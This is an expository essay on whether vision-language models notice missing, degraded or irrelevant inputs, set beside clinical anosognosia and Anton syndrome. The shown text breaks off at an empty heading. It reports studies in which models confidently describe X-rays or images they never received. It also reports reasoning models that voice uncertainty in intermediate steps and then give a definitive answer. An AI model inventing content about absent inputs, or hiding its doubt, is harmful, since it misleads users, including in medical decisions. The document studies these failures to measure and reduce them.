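# Whether AI models can know when their inputs are missing, degraded or irrelevant

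## What would count as knowing that an input is missing, degraded or irrelevant?

Vision-language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, take images and text and answer in text. Suppose a user types "Which fracture does this X-ray show?", attaches the file, and the upload fails without an error message. The model receives only the question. It could answer that no X-ray arrived, or it could answer "a hairline fracture near the wrist" in the tone it would use for a real X-ray, and the user would have no reason to doubt it. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "mirage" for a confident description of an image that nobody supplied, and reports that the leading models of late 2025 readily produced such descriptions.

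Whether a model knows that an input is missing, degraded or irrelevant may not have a single yes-or-no answer, because "know" covers several abilities that can occur separately. The three problems also reach the model as quite different data, whether the input is a picture, a recording, a document or a web search result.

### How an image reaches the model

A language model works on a sequence of tokens. A text token is a word or a piece of a word, which the model represents as a long list of numbers. A picture has to take the same form before the model can use it. The open-weight Qwen3-VL models do this with a vision encoder and a small network called the merger (Qwen, 2025). The encoder turns the picture into a grid of features, and the merger compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token, a list of numbers of the length that the language model expects. The language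 model then processes the visual and text tokens together.

Most of the models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) also have a vision encoder, which cuts the picture into squares 16 pixels wide. An X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 squares, which a merger like Qwen's would reduce to 256 visual tokens. Qwen's encoder produces more tokens for a larger picture, while Google DeepMind caps the number at one of five values between 70 and 1,120. Some models use a different design. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no separate encoder and projects raw squares 48 pixels wide straight into the language model. Llama 3.2 Vision brings in image features through extra connections inside the network, without placing them in the text sequence.

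In the X-ray example, if the upload fails, the sequence contains the words of the question and no visual tokens. Unless the surrounding software adds a note about the failure, the only clue is that "this X-ray" refers to something that is not there. If a black picture arrives, the model receives all 256 visual tokens, but every one comes from dark pixels. If a photograph of a dog arrives, the visual tokens are normal and rich in information, so the model can find the problem only by comparing the picture with the question.

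Researchers often use one of these conditions as a substitute for another. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026), for example, tested whether models register a missing image by showing them a black one of the same size. This keeps the token count the same and changes only the content, but the choice of substitute affects the result. Qwen2.5-VL-72B invented an answer for 40.4% of the black images but only 9.4% of images of random noise, while the 7-billion-parameter version did so more often for noise (67.9%) than for black images (45.8%). A figure for black images is therefore weak evidence about what a model does when an upload fails.

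### Three kinds of input gap, and some hard cases

An input gap occurs when an input that the request relies on is absent, too degraded to use, or irrelevant to the question. The failed upload is an absent input. A black frame and a recording obscured by static are degraded inputs, because they arrive without the information they were supposed to contain. The dog is an example of an irrelevant input.

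Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, sort images in much the same way, into related, unrelated but real, and blank or noisy. They also separate unrelated images from a different domain, which are easy to reject, from those in the same domain with the wrong content, which are hard. An extreme example of the hard case is an X-ray of the right bone from the wrong patient. If neither the X-ray nor the question includes a name, the input contains no evidence of the mistake, and no model could know about it. A fair test therefore has to leave some evidence of the problem in the input.

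Most of the difficulty in the definition comes from the words "relies on", because many questions about images can be answered without them. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks (standard test sets) when the images were removed. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports an exploratory test in which, for 2,190 of 4,751 questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Luck could explain many of these correct answers, since each question got five tries, but not all of them.

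Whether a correct guess shows that the model had the input it needed depends on what the user asked. "How many bones does a human hand have?" does not rely on the X-ray that accompanies it, so a model that answers has done nothing wrong. "How many bones are visible in this X-ray?" asks for a reading of the film, and the textbook number does not provide one even if it turns out to be right. Test sets rarely separate the two types cleanly. Hong and Quan concede that a model can legitimately answer some of their questions from general knowledge, and that their scoring counts such answers as failures.

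Whether a partly legible scan is too degraded to use depends on the question. Suppose a prescription shows the drug's name clearly but the dose is smeared. A model can use the scan to answer "Which drug is this?" but not "How much should I take?" If a user asks both, refusing both is a failure on the first question. The best reply names the drug and says that the dose is unreadable.

A relevant document can lack the one fact needed to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if and only if some plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. In its example, the question is "What country does Ali live in?" and the document says that Ali lives in Paris. That is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the document adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille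 at the weekend. The first version is legible and on topic, and no file is missing, but it lacks information, which is what matters to the user. I therefore class this case as a missing input, of the smallest and hardest kind.

Joren and colleagues found that strong models still answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. A question can therefore be answerable even when the document provided is insufficient, and a model may be right to answer from other knowledge, provided it says that the document does not settle the question.

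### Knowledge gaps and ordinary hallucination

A knowledge gap is the lack of a fact, either because the model never learned it or because nobody has established it. It differs from an input gap in what would fix it. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a dog owner whose vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give. Even a model with perfect knowledge of prednisone couldn't answer, because the owner left out the dog's weight. Adding the weight to the request would fix the problem. No further detail from the user would help with a question that nobody can answer, and if the model merely never learned a fact, it needs more training or a search.

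Kirichenko and colleagues found that models from 2024 and early 2025 coped fairly well with questions that have no known answer, but struggled with the other kinds of question that a model should not answer outright, including those with missing context. Being able to admit ignorance about the world does not seem to make a model able to notice that a request lacks necessary information.

Ordinary hallucination is a different failure, in which the model receives the input but gets a detail of it wrong. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models released in 2026 on real photographs edited to remove one essential part, such as the spout of a kettle, and asked whether that part was visible. The models correctly answered "not visible" for only 40–70% of the edited photographs, compared with 98% for human annotators, although the models were right about 94–100% of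 the originals. Despite the benchmark's name, no input is missing, because the model receives the photograph, which shows that the kettle has no spout.

Asadi and colleagues distinguish hallucination, which fills in unsupported details within a valid frame, from a mirage, which sets up a false frame in which an image exists. If a model describes a spout that isn't in a photograph, anyone can check the photograph, and a second look may correct the error. But if it describes an X-ray it never received, looking again won't help until someone sends the file.

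### Registering, acting and reporting

In the weakest sense of "know", a model knows about a gap in its input if the gap changes its internal activations or the probabilities it gives to possible answers. Some difference is almost guaranteed, since removing 256 tokens from the input changes the activations in any network. The difference is interesting only if it is consistent enough to identify the gap in new cases.

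Researchers usually test for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's internal activations. They run the model on many examples with and without the gap and record the activations at some layer as a list of numbers *h*. Training the probe finds a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* such that *w·h + b* is positive for the cases with the gap and negative for the rest. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on examples not used in training. Hong and Quan trained probes on nine open-weight models, using 1,000 real pictures and 1,000 black ones, and at the best layer every probe reached at least 99% accuracy.

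A probe can show that an outside classifier can find the information, but not whether the model uses it. A probe can also pick up the wrong property. Luo and colleagues trained one that separated edited photographs from originals better than the model's own answers did, but they warn that it may detect traces of the editing rather than that a part is missing. With black images, the task may be too easy, because they differ so much from photographs that a failure to separate the two would be surprising.

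In the second sense, the gap changes what the model does. Researchers can test for this by asking the same question with and without the input and comparing the responses. *Mirage Probes* (2026) writes the two responses as *M(x, q)* and *M(∅, q)*, where *x* is the image, *q* the question and *∅* the absence of an image. If the responses are alike, the image probably contributed little, whereas a difference means that the gap had an effect, though not necessarily a helpful one. In the exploratory test from *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, GPT-5.5 returned an empty response in 79% of cases without the image and in 38% of cases with it. A cap on output length may explain part of this, but the behaviour still changed with the gap, and a user could not learn the reason from an empty response.

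In the third and strongest sense, the model reports the gap in its response. This report, or flag, can accompany an answer, as in "No X-ray came through, but after a fall onto an outstretched hand the usual break is near the wrist." Abstention, which means declining to answer, is different, because a model can abstain without flagging the gap, as in "I cannot give medical diagnoses." Published figures often mix the two. For example, when Asadi and colleagues tallied the diagnoses that one model gave for non-existent scans, they put remarks about the missing image, refusals on safety grounds and empty replies into a single category, though only the remarks about the missing image are flags.

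The model also has to report the problem to the user. Kirichenko and colleagues observed reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, expressing uncertainty in those steps and then giving a definitive final answer.

Hong and Quan provide the best evidence that a model can satisfy one of the three senses of knowing without satisfying another. They asked each of nine models 1,000 questions with the picture blacked out. They measured whether the black picture made sentences such as "The image is completely black" more probable, and how far it shifted the probabilities of the words in the answer.

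- In 5.6% of the 9,000 cases the first measure did not rise enough to count, so by this test the gap did not register.
- In 18.6% it registered, but the probabilities of the answer hardly moved.
- In 28.1% it registered and the probabilities moved, yet the model still gave an invented answer.
- In the remaining 47.8% the model refused or said that the picture was blank.

In the second group, the model registers the problem with little effect on its behaviour, while in the third its behaviour changes but it doesn't properly report the problem. Two annotators who did not know the labels checked a small sample and found that 20 of 25 answers from the third group gave no sign that anything was wrong with the picture. They also found some acknowledgement of the blank picture in about a third of the sampled answers from the second group, which is unexpected given that group's label. The exact shares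 are less reliable than the pattern because they depend on where Hong and Quan set their thresholds. Other reasonable settings put the third group anywhere from 14.7% to 35.8%.

None of the three senses requires a model to be conscious. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates awareness as a function, which researchers can measure, from subjective experience, for which no accepted test exists. One of the functions it reviews is metacognition, which means monitoring one's own mental or computational states and forming beliefs on that basis. A model doesn't need metacognition to notice that no X-ray came with the question, because that is a fact about the input. It does need metacognition to make claims about its own processing, such as "I answered from the wording of the question alone" or "The film would probably change my answer". In people, such monitoring can fail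 after brain damage, and unawareness of one's own deficit is called anosognosia.

### Counting flags

A flag is evidence of knowledge only if it depends on whether there is a gap. Three numbers measure this. Recall is the share of real gaps that the model flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of intact requests that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

Suppose that 1,000 requests arrive and that 20 of them lack an input. A model with a recall of 90% flags 18 of the 20. With a false-alarm rate of 1% it also flags about 10 of the 980 intact requests. That makes about 28 flags, of which 18 are correct, a precision of about 65%. So roughly one flag in three tells a user to resend a file that arrived safely, even though both underlying rates look excellent. The reason is that intact requests outnumber the others by 49 to 1. In general, with *p* for the share of requests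 that have a gap, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate,

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The same model would have a precision of about 8% if one request in a thousand had a gap, and of more than 99% if three-quarters did, as in the test set of Miah and colleagues. Such a test set is sensible for comparing detectors, but precision measured on it is a poor guide to how often flags would be right in ordinary use.

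The formula also explains why a model that always flags knows nothing. The table compares four policies on the same 1,000 requests.

| Policy | Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the example | 90% | 1% | 18 | about 10 | about 65% |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Flag half at random | 50% | 50% | 10 | 490 | 2% |
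| Flag nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | undefined |

A model that flags every request has perfect recall, but its precision is only the share of requests that have gaps, the same as if it flagged requests at random. Its flags carry no information, because they appear whether or not there is a gap. Miah and colleagues note that a detector that refused every input would likewise let no invented answer through but would be useless, so they also report the detector's accuracy. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, compare the precision of a model's flags with that of flags placed at random. They also judge flags more strictly, counting a claim that the evidence is insufficient as correct only if the model's answer changes once they restore the missing input.

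Even recall can mislead if it combines different kinds of requests. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) contains questions about several views of one scene, and in one run the models received the questions without any images. Gemma-4-31B refused all 300 questions about consistency between views and 293 of 300 about spatial relations, but only 21 of 700 that asked it to count things. Its pooled recall was 47%, which is far from the rate for any of the three groups. No question came with images, so the wording of the question must have made the difference. The run also doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, and refusing all 300 consistency questions is good evidence that the model detects missing images only if it answers those questions when the images are present.

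## Why do some patients not notice that they have lost sight or movement?

The neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the word "anosognosia" in 1914 for patients who did not recognise that one side of their body was paralysed. Neurologists now also use it for many other deficits, including blindness. Some of these patients can hold a conversation and follow instructions, and they constantly encounter evidence of their loss, so the process that would normally make them aware of it must have failed. Many current theories hold that noticing a loss requires an expectation, a comparison and a judgement, but they differ over which of these has failed.

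### Blindness without awareness

The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote about a woman named Harpaste, who suddenly went blind and did not know it. She noticed a change but thought her rooms were too dark, and kept asking her attendant to move her to other ones. *When visual metacognition fails* (Michel, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites this as the first description of Anton syndrome, in which a person is completely blind but unaware of it. The usual cause is damage to both occipital lobes, the areas at the back of the brain that process vision.

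Some patients with the syndrome describe things that are not there. When an examiner held up a comb, one man said it was a small exercise book. The examiner asked whether he might be remembering an exercise book rather than seeing one. He answered, "I do see that there is an exercise book". Other patients describe nothing but insist that their sight is fine. One man would not guess how many fingers his doctor was holding up, but shouted that he could see well.

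*Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man with old damage at the back of the left hemisphere who had a large bleed at the back of the right one. Five days later he could name the hospital and the month, and he said he could see. When the doctors showed him a pair of scissors, he reported seeing a white coat. The doctors could not rule out delirium, which is a common problem in judging such cases.

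Patients can continue to deny that they were blind even after their sight returns. *SMART ANTON* (Nagysomkuti Mertse and Müri, 2022) describes a man who recovered most of his vision over about two months. He was glad to have it back, but maintained that he had never been blind and blamed his glasses.

Barojas-Alvarez, Longoria-Ibarrola and colleagues (2021) point out in *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia* that most people blinded by brain damage know that they are blind. Something else must therefore go wrong in those who don't.

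### How common unawareness is

Anton syndrome is rare, but many patients who lose part of their sight are unaware of the loss. Hemianopia is blindness in one half of the visual field, often after a stroke. Michel and colleagues collect six estimates of the share of patients who are unaware of it: 19%, 41%, 55%, 62%, 85% and 88%. Timing may explain part of the spread, since the study that found 19% tested patients within a week of the stroke and the one that found 62% tested them within 24 hours. Patients who are unaware of their hemianopia rarely invent objects in the blind half. They often accept the loss once a clinician maps their visual field and shows them the result, although some remain unaware for months.

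Eye disease can have the same effect. Age-related macular degeneration destroys the centre of the retina, which people use for reading and recognising faces. In a study of 153 people with the disease, 56% did not know they had blind spots when both eyes were open, though some spots were 30 degrees across. In two other studies, the share was 84% and 98%. Michel and colleagues also cite a figure that only half of people with open-angle glaucoma know they have it. This is weaker evidence, because people with early glaucoma may not have lost any vision yet.

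Patients can also lose colour vision without noticing. One man called every object greyish, but when his doctors confronted him with the problem, he was astonished and blamed the lighting. They asked whether he had found it hard to eat colourless food. He said he had not, because you just know what colour food is, and spinach is green. His general knowledge was intact and seems to have made up for the colour he could no longer see.

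For paralysis of one side of the body (hemiplegia), *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* gives rates of unawareness after right-hemisphere damage of 32% in the very first phase, 18% within the first week and 5% at six months. Treatment studies need to account for this decline, because many patients recover awareness without treatment.

Clinicians distinguish anosognosia from anosodiaphoria, in which a patient admits the paralysis but shows no concern about it. *Body schema and body image as internal representations of the body* lists both, alongside outright denial. Patients' actions can also contradict what they say. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou (2010) note in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* that some patients admit they are paralysed and then try to walk, while others deny it and stay in bed. The answer to a single question such as "Can you move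 your arm?" therefore reveals only part of what a patient knows.

### The comparator account of paralysis

Researchers have worked out the mechanism in most detail for movement. Suppose a doctor asks a patient to raise a paralysed left arm. According to the standard model of motor control, this happens:

1. The patient forms an intention, and the brain prepares a motor command.
2. A copy of the command goes to an internal predictor, which works out what the movement should feel and look like.
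3. Feedback arrives from the arm and the eyes.
4. A comparator checks the prediction against the feedback. If they differ enough, it sends an error signal, and the patient becomes aware that the movement has failed.

Let *p* be the predicted feedback, *f* the actual feedback and *θ* a threshold. The comparator sends an error signal only if |*p* − *f*| > *θ*. In healthy people *θ* is above zero, so they correct small errors in their movements without noticing them.

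The sense that we have moved comes mostly from the prediction in step 2, and feedback matters mainly when it contradicts that prediction. If the prediction is intact and no error signal follows, a patient who tries to raise a paralysed arm should feel that it went up. This matches how some patients behave. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* quotes a description of a woman, CR, who tried to move her paralysed arm when asked and after a few seconds seemed satisfied with the result.

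Kenneth Heilman, Chris Frith and Annamaria Berti, each with colleagues, place the fault at different points.

| Account | Intention and prediction | Feedback | Comparator | Why there is no error signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilman | absent | arrives | works | The patient expected no movement, and none occurred |
| Frith | intact | missing or neglected | works | Nothing contradicts the prediction |
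| Berti | intact | arrives | damaged | The mismatch goes undetected |

The evidence for Heilman's account comes largely from one patient. When a person squeezes with either hand, the chest muscles on both sides normally contract. In 1994 Heilman's group asked a man with anosognosia to squeeze with his weak hand, and neither side contracted, as if he had formed no intention. But the man could apparently still squeeze a little with that hand, so Berti's group questioned the diagnosis. They later recorded muscle activity on the paralysed side of one of their own patients when the patient tried to reach with that arm. Another patient, a 27-year-old man, strained hard to lift his arm and was surprised when it did not move.

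Jenkinson and Fotopoulou also describe a larger test of whether patients can still represent a movement. Eight patients with anosognosia and ten paralysed patients without it looked at a picture of a handle, half pink and half yellow, and said which half their thumb would touch if they grasped it. The experimenters checked the answers for the paralysed hand against real grasps by the other hand, its mirror image. Both groups were right about 80% of the time, so the unaware patients could plan a movement as well as the aware ones. This is hard to reconcile with Heilman's account as a general explanation. His account also leaves unclear why some patients feel that they have moved.

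*Shared Cortical Anatomy for Motor Awareness and Motor Control* (2005) supported Berti's account with brain scans of paralysed patients who obstinately claimed that they could move. Denial was associated with damage to areas that program movement, particularly premotor areas 6 and 44, and also to motor area 4 and the somatosensory cortex. Berti's group suggested that the network that controls a function may also monitor it, so one injury can remove both the function and the awareness of its loss. The scans alone do not settle the argument with Heilman, since damage to areas that program movement might also abolish the intention to move. According to Blakeslee's *Discovering That Denial of Paralysis Is Not Just a Problem of the Mind*, Berti answered that a related region, the supplementary motor area, is largely undamaged in these patients.

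### The false-hand experiment

Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, tested whether an intention to move can override what a patient sees. They showed a realistic rubber hand to four paralysed patients with anosognosia and four without, all of whom took it for their own left hand. In some trials the patients were to move the hand themselves, and in others they expected an experimenter to move it or expected no movement. In the critical trials the rubber hand stayed still. Afterwards the researchers asked, "Did your left hand move?"

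The patients with anosognosia tended to say that the hand had moved if they had intended to move it, but readily admitted that it had stayed still if they had expected someone else to move it. The other four patients never claimed that a motionless hand had moved.

The experiment had only four patients in each group. Its main statistic, a Mann–Whitney *U* of 16, is the highest possible for groups of that size, which means every patient in one group showed the effect more strongly than every patient in the other. Chance alone would produce that order once in 70 times. This is respectable evidence for such a small experiment, but the published *P* < 0.001 makes it look much stronger than it is.

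The design still rules out several explanations. The patients saw the hand and could tell when it was not moving, so Frith's account, in which they were simply missing the feedback, does not explain their error. They could also notice contradictions in general. They made the error only when their own prediction conflicted with the evidence.

The comparator account is incomplete. Some patients know that their leg is paralysed but not that their arm is, which would require a separate comparator for each function. Failing to notice one missed movement also does not explain why a patient who has fallen out of bed several times still expects to walk. Something must also keep the falls from changing what the patient believes.

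### What patients learn from a video

If a patient's intention to move keeps them from noticing the evidence of their paralysis, they may accept that evidence more easily when they are not trying to move. In a case from 2009, doctors filmed a woman with severe anosognosia while they asked her to reach for the examiner's hand with her paralysed left hand. She reached with her right hand instead, and when the examiner pressed her to use the left, she did nothing. When she watched the film, she recognised her paralysis at once, and the insight lasted. She said later that she had kept hoping she could move.

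The film showed her the failure from outside and at a time when she was not trying to move, and either may have helped. Some patients who deny their own paralysis answer correctly when a doctor asks "How well could I walk if I were in your state?", so point of view seems to matter even without a film.

Later results are encouraging but limited. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* describes two more patients, one 15 days and one 89 days after a stroke, who regained awareness after seeing themselves on video. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, found only nine treatment studies, none with more than eight patients. In one, from 2024, a patient improved dramatically with video feedback and then relapsed. In another, four patients with long-standing anosognosia became more aware after attempting actions,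 failing and analysing their errors. Spontaneous recovery could explain a gradual gain, but it is less likely to explain a change that occurs during a video.

### Deficits that a person has to infer

The woman in the film learned of her paralysis from evidence, as an outside observer would. In 1990 the neurologist David Levine proposed that patients always have to discover a deficit in a similar way. People who lose part of their vision do not see a black patch in its place, just as hardly anyone notices the natural blind spot in each eye. A person who loses the left half of the visual field has to work it out from events, such as bumping into door frames on the left.

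Levine also held that loss of sensation, combined with broader cognitive problems, prevents paralysed patients from discovering their paralysis. According to Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, direct tests did not support this claim. The idea that people infer their deficits does not depend on this claim, and Michel and colleagues build on that idea.

The cognitive awareness model, which Robin Morris and Daniel Mograbi developed for Alzheimer's disease, describes the inference as a sequence. A comparator checks how a person has just performed against a "personal database" of how well the person usually performs. If it detects a failure, it updates the database and sends a signal to a metacognitive awareness system, which makes the person aware of the deficit. The sequence can break at three points:

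- In executive anosognosia the comparator fails, so nothing marks the poor performance as poor.
- In mnemonic anosognosia the database does not update. The person may notice a failure at the time but keeps an outdated picture of his or her abilities.
- In primary anosognosia the awareness system itself fails, so the signal does not lead to awareness.

Morris and Mograbi added local comparators for particular senses and functions to account for unnoticed blindness and paralysis. Michel and colleagues accept the general scheme but object that it does not explain why a visual comparator gives no signal. The reasons may be quite different for a person with slowly worsening glaucoma and a person who sees an imaginary exercise book.

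### Expectation, comparison and judgement

According to Michel, Gao, Mazor, Kletenik and Rahnev, a person must do three things to notice a loss of vision: form an expectation of what normal vision would provide, compare it with the input that arrives, and make a metacognitive judgment about what any mismatch implies about their sight. They say that for visual metacognition "no news is good news", meaning that if no mismatch signal reaches the last stage, the person goes on believing that their sight is normal.

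This default explains why patients can fail to notice a loss even without any signal that their vision is normal. It also means that patients with very different injuries can make the same false claim. The framework describes three main ways this can happen.

**Filling-in.** The brain may replace the missing input with its own images, which then match the expectation. These images are not enough to cause anosognosia, since people with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who have poor or no sight, see vivid hallucinations but know about their deficit. Reality monitoring must also fail, so that the person mistakes an internal image for something seen. This would explain the man with the comb, but not patients who describe nothing at all. There is also no evidence that people with hemianopia fill in an entire half of the visual field.

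Some patients may not notice that they have lost sight because they have no usable expectation to compare their vision with. People may judge whether their vision has changed by imagining how things used to look, which uses parts of the visual system. If a stroke has damaged those parts, the imagined scene may be missing the same half, or the same colours, as the real one, so the patient finds no difference between them. In slow eye disease, the expectation may instead change along with the loss, until the person expects poor vision.

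**Faulty judgement.** The error signal may be good, but the metacognitive system does not use it to revise the patient's belief. Michel and colleagues point to the few patients with Anton syndrome whose injury lies in the pathways before the visual cortex. These patients tend to also have damage to the prefrontal cortex, which researchers link to metacognition. In another study, people unaware of their hemianopia were overconfident when solving riddles, compared with people who knew about theirs. Their poor self-judgement may have preceded the stroke or resulted from it.

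*Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* describes the problem of judgement in Bayesian terms. How far a belief should move depends on how precise it is relative to the new evidence. If the belief has precision π₀ and the evidence has precision π₁, the standard rule moves the belief by a fraction π₁/(π₀ + π₁) of the gap between them. A patient who is very sure of being able to move, or who treats the evidence as unreliable, would hardly change their mind after failing to move.

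### Is partial loss easier to notice than total loss?

Michel and colleagues use the framework to predict that patients should find it easier to detect a partial loss than a complete one, because enough of the visual system has to survive to form an expectation that the poor input can violate. In support, they cite several patients who realised that they had a deficit only when their vision began to return. Similarly, the man who mistook scissors for a white coat admitted that his sight was poor at around the time he could identify objects close to his face, about a month after his stroke.

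Over a month, however, vision may recover while swelling also goes down, confusion clears and the patient has more failures to learn from. A better test is a patient whose awareness of the loss changes without a matching change in vision. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* (Yew, Abdul halim and colleagues, 2014) describes one. A man's first stroke left him able to perceive only light, and he did not deny his loss. He recovered well enough to read. Five years later, a second stroke left him able to detect hand movements, which is slightly better than perceiving only light. This time he claimed he could see, and said he needed support to walk because his body was weak. After a week he stopped denying the problem, although his measured vision was the same.

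This man noticed the more severe loss and missed the milder one, and he regained awareness of his loss without any measured improvement in his vision. The case shows that the amount of remaining vision does not alone determine whether a patient notices the loss. It does not refute the prediction, because the second stroke added to the damage from the first and may have affected his judgement as well as his vision, and bedside tests of sight are crude.

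The overall rates also fit the prediction poorly. Most people who go completely blind from brain damage know it, but according to Michel and colleagues, more than half of those who lose half their visual field (hemianopia) are unaware of it at first. One possible reply is that hemianopia may be a total loss within the missing half, and that the good half handles most daily tasks, so there are few failures to notice. Awareness would then depend on how much machinery survives for the lost part of vision, not on how much a person can still see. This would make the prediction more plausible but also harder to test.

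### Rival explanations

An early theory held that injury disconnects the brain's visual areas from its language areas, which then produce a made-up answer. This could explain why patients talk about things they cannot see, but not why they behave as if they could see them. A patient described by Barojas-Alvarez and colleagues tripped over his furniture, complained to his wife about the mess and repeatedly asked for the keys to his truck. If the injury had only disconnected his speech from his vision, he should have acted as if he knew he could not see.

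Others have seen anosognosia as a psychological defence. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes how Weinstein and Kahn asked relatives about patients' earlier personalities and learned that those with anosognosia had more often coped with problems by denying them. A psychological defence does not explain why people with hemianopia or eye disease usually accept their loss when they see objective proof. It also does not fit the false-hand experiment, in which the same patients readily admitted that the hand was still when they had not meant to move it.

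Emotion can still influence awareness. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Besharati, Forkel and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that induced positive and negative emotions in patients. Kim and colleagues report that the negative emotions improved awareness. If denial served to protect patients from distress, one would expect roughly the opposite.

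Neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space, is a stronger alternative explanation because it often accompanies anosognosia, but it cannot explain every case, since each can occur without the other. Neglect of one side also cannot explain why a patient doesn't notice the loss of all colour vision or a blind spot in the centre of vision. In one patient, training with prism glasses improved the neglect but did not change the unawareness of paralysis.

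Memory loss might prevent patients from recalling what normal sight was like or how often they have failed to see something. It probably contributes to some cases of Anton syndrome. However, many people who are unaware of hemianopia or eye disease have no memory problem. Patients with Anton syndrome also usually learn that they are blind over time and remain aware of it, which would be odd if they could not retain the information.

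### What lesion networks add

Newer studies look for brain networks that different injuries have in common. In *Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia*, Kletenik, Gaudet and colleagues (2023) studied 267 brain injuries that had caused blindness or weakness, including some in patients who were unaware of the loss. They used scans of 1,000 healthy people to identify the regions that normally connect to each injured area. Unawareness of blindness was associated with injuries connected to the visual association cortex and the posterior cingulate, and unawareness of weakness with injuries connected to the insula, the supplementary motor area and the anterior cingulate. The two conditions shared a network around the hippocampus and the precuneus, which are both involved in memory. Kletenik told Medical Xpress (2023) that people need such structures to compare what they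 see with information from the past.

*Convergence of Visual and Motor Awareness in Human Parietal Cortex* (Pini, Bisio and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two conditions but found a different common factor. Each condition involved damage specific to vision or movement, along with disconnection between frontal and parietal regions that support attention, motor control and the integration of the senses. Both groups of researchers inferred the connections from healthy brains instead of measuring them in the patients. In both studies, damage to a sense or to the control of a limb was not enough to explain the unawareness, but it remains unclear whether the additional factor is memory, attention or both.

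It looks increasingly unlikely that damage to a single site explains why some patients don't notice their paralysis. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* reports on 174 patients with right-hemisphere strokes and implicates three systems together: a premotor loop, the limbic system, which is important for emotion and memory, and a network for attention. In a study that *The ABCs of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* summarises, damage to the insula and nearby structures was decisive in the first days after a stroke, but patients whose unawareness persisted tended to have further damage in areas such as the premotor cortex, the cingulate gyrus, the hippocampus and the amygdala.

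## How far does the clinical account carry over to a language model?

Michel and colleagues built their framework for vision and leave open whether it applies beyond it. Applying it to a language model requires finding something in the model that could correspond to each stage: an expectation, a received signal, a comparison, a judgement and a report.

### The stages in a model

A person who goes blind can compare the present with a memory of seeing, but in the failed X-ray upload the model has no memory of the X-ray, so it has to infer from the request that there should be an image. "Which fracture does this X-ray show?" clearly implies one. "What is the right dose?" is less clear, because the user may not have meant to attach a prescription.

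The model receives a sequence of tokens, which may or may not include visual ones. It could compare the question with the visual input in its attention layers, where the activations at each token draw on those at earlier tokens. The activations at "X-ray" could reflect both the word and the lack of any picture before it. But engineers don't build a comparator into the network, so a model has one only if training produced it. Hong and Quan's probes show that a model holds information about a blank picture, but they don't show that anything in the model compares that information with the question.

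The model then has to interpret the mismatch. The upload may have failed, the user may be about to send the file, or the user may have copied the question from an exam paper and want the most likely answer. A model could detect that there is no picture and wrongly assume the question came from an exam paper, which would be a failure of judgement.

Whether the model reports the problem also depends on the task. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) tested four models on chest images with a disc or a star added to the lungs. When told to describe everything, including anything unexpected, the models mentioned the disc in 67–96% of cases. When told to count the ribs, the two OpenAI models never mentioned it, and Anthropic's Sonnet, the best of the four, mentioned it in 70% of cases. The experiment used only twelve base images, two of which were not X-rays, and it tested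 an added object rather than a missing input. Still, it shows that a model can leave out something it would report under a broader instruction.

| Stage | In a patient | In a model | How it could fail in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Memory of normal sight | The wording of the request | The wording does not clearly call for an input |
| Received signal | Signals from the eyes | The tokens in the context | Invented text takes the place of the input |
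| Comparison | Expected against actual vision | Possibly attention between the request and the other tokens | Training never produced such a check |
| Judgement | A belief about one's own sight | Treating the mismatch as a missing file | The model treats the request as an exam question |
| Report | "I cannot see" | A flag in the answer | The task or the training favours a plain answer |

Michel and colleagues distinguish input failures, in which the metacognitive system gets a bad signal, from computation failures, in which it reasons badly from a good one. The distinction also matters for repairing a language model, because training it to report honestly would help little if it never compares the request with the input it received.

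### Four predictions

If the mapping holds, what clinicians have seen in patients leads to four predictions about models.

1. Models should notice partial gaps more often than total ones. Michel and colleagues predict the same for patients. A model that receives two of three promised pictures has an example of what is missing, while a model that receives none has only the wording.
2. Seeing its own faulty output should help a model notice a problem. Many patients discover a deficit only when they fail a test they expected to pass, and some do so when they watch themselves on video.
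3. Invented content should pass as input when a model does not keep track of where it came from. An old account of Anton syndrome describes a patient who hears someone light a match and believes he sees it. Once a model has written "the X-ray shows a hairline fracture", that sentence is in its context and may serve as evidence for the next one.
4. A gap should sometimes register without appearing in the answer. Some people who are unaware of their hemianopia still turn their heads more often towards the blind side, as if something in them had taken the loss into account.

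### Models with reduced precision

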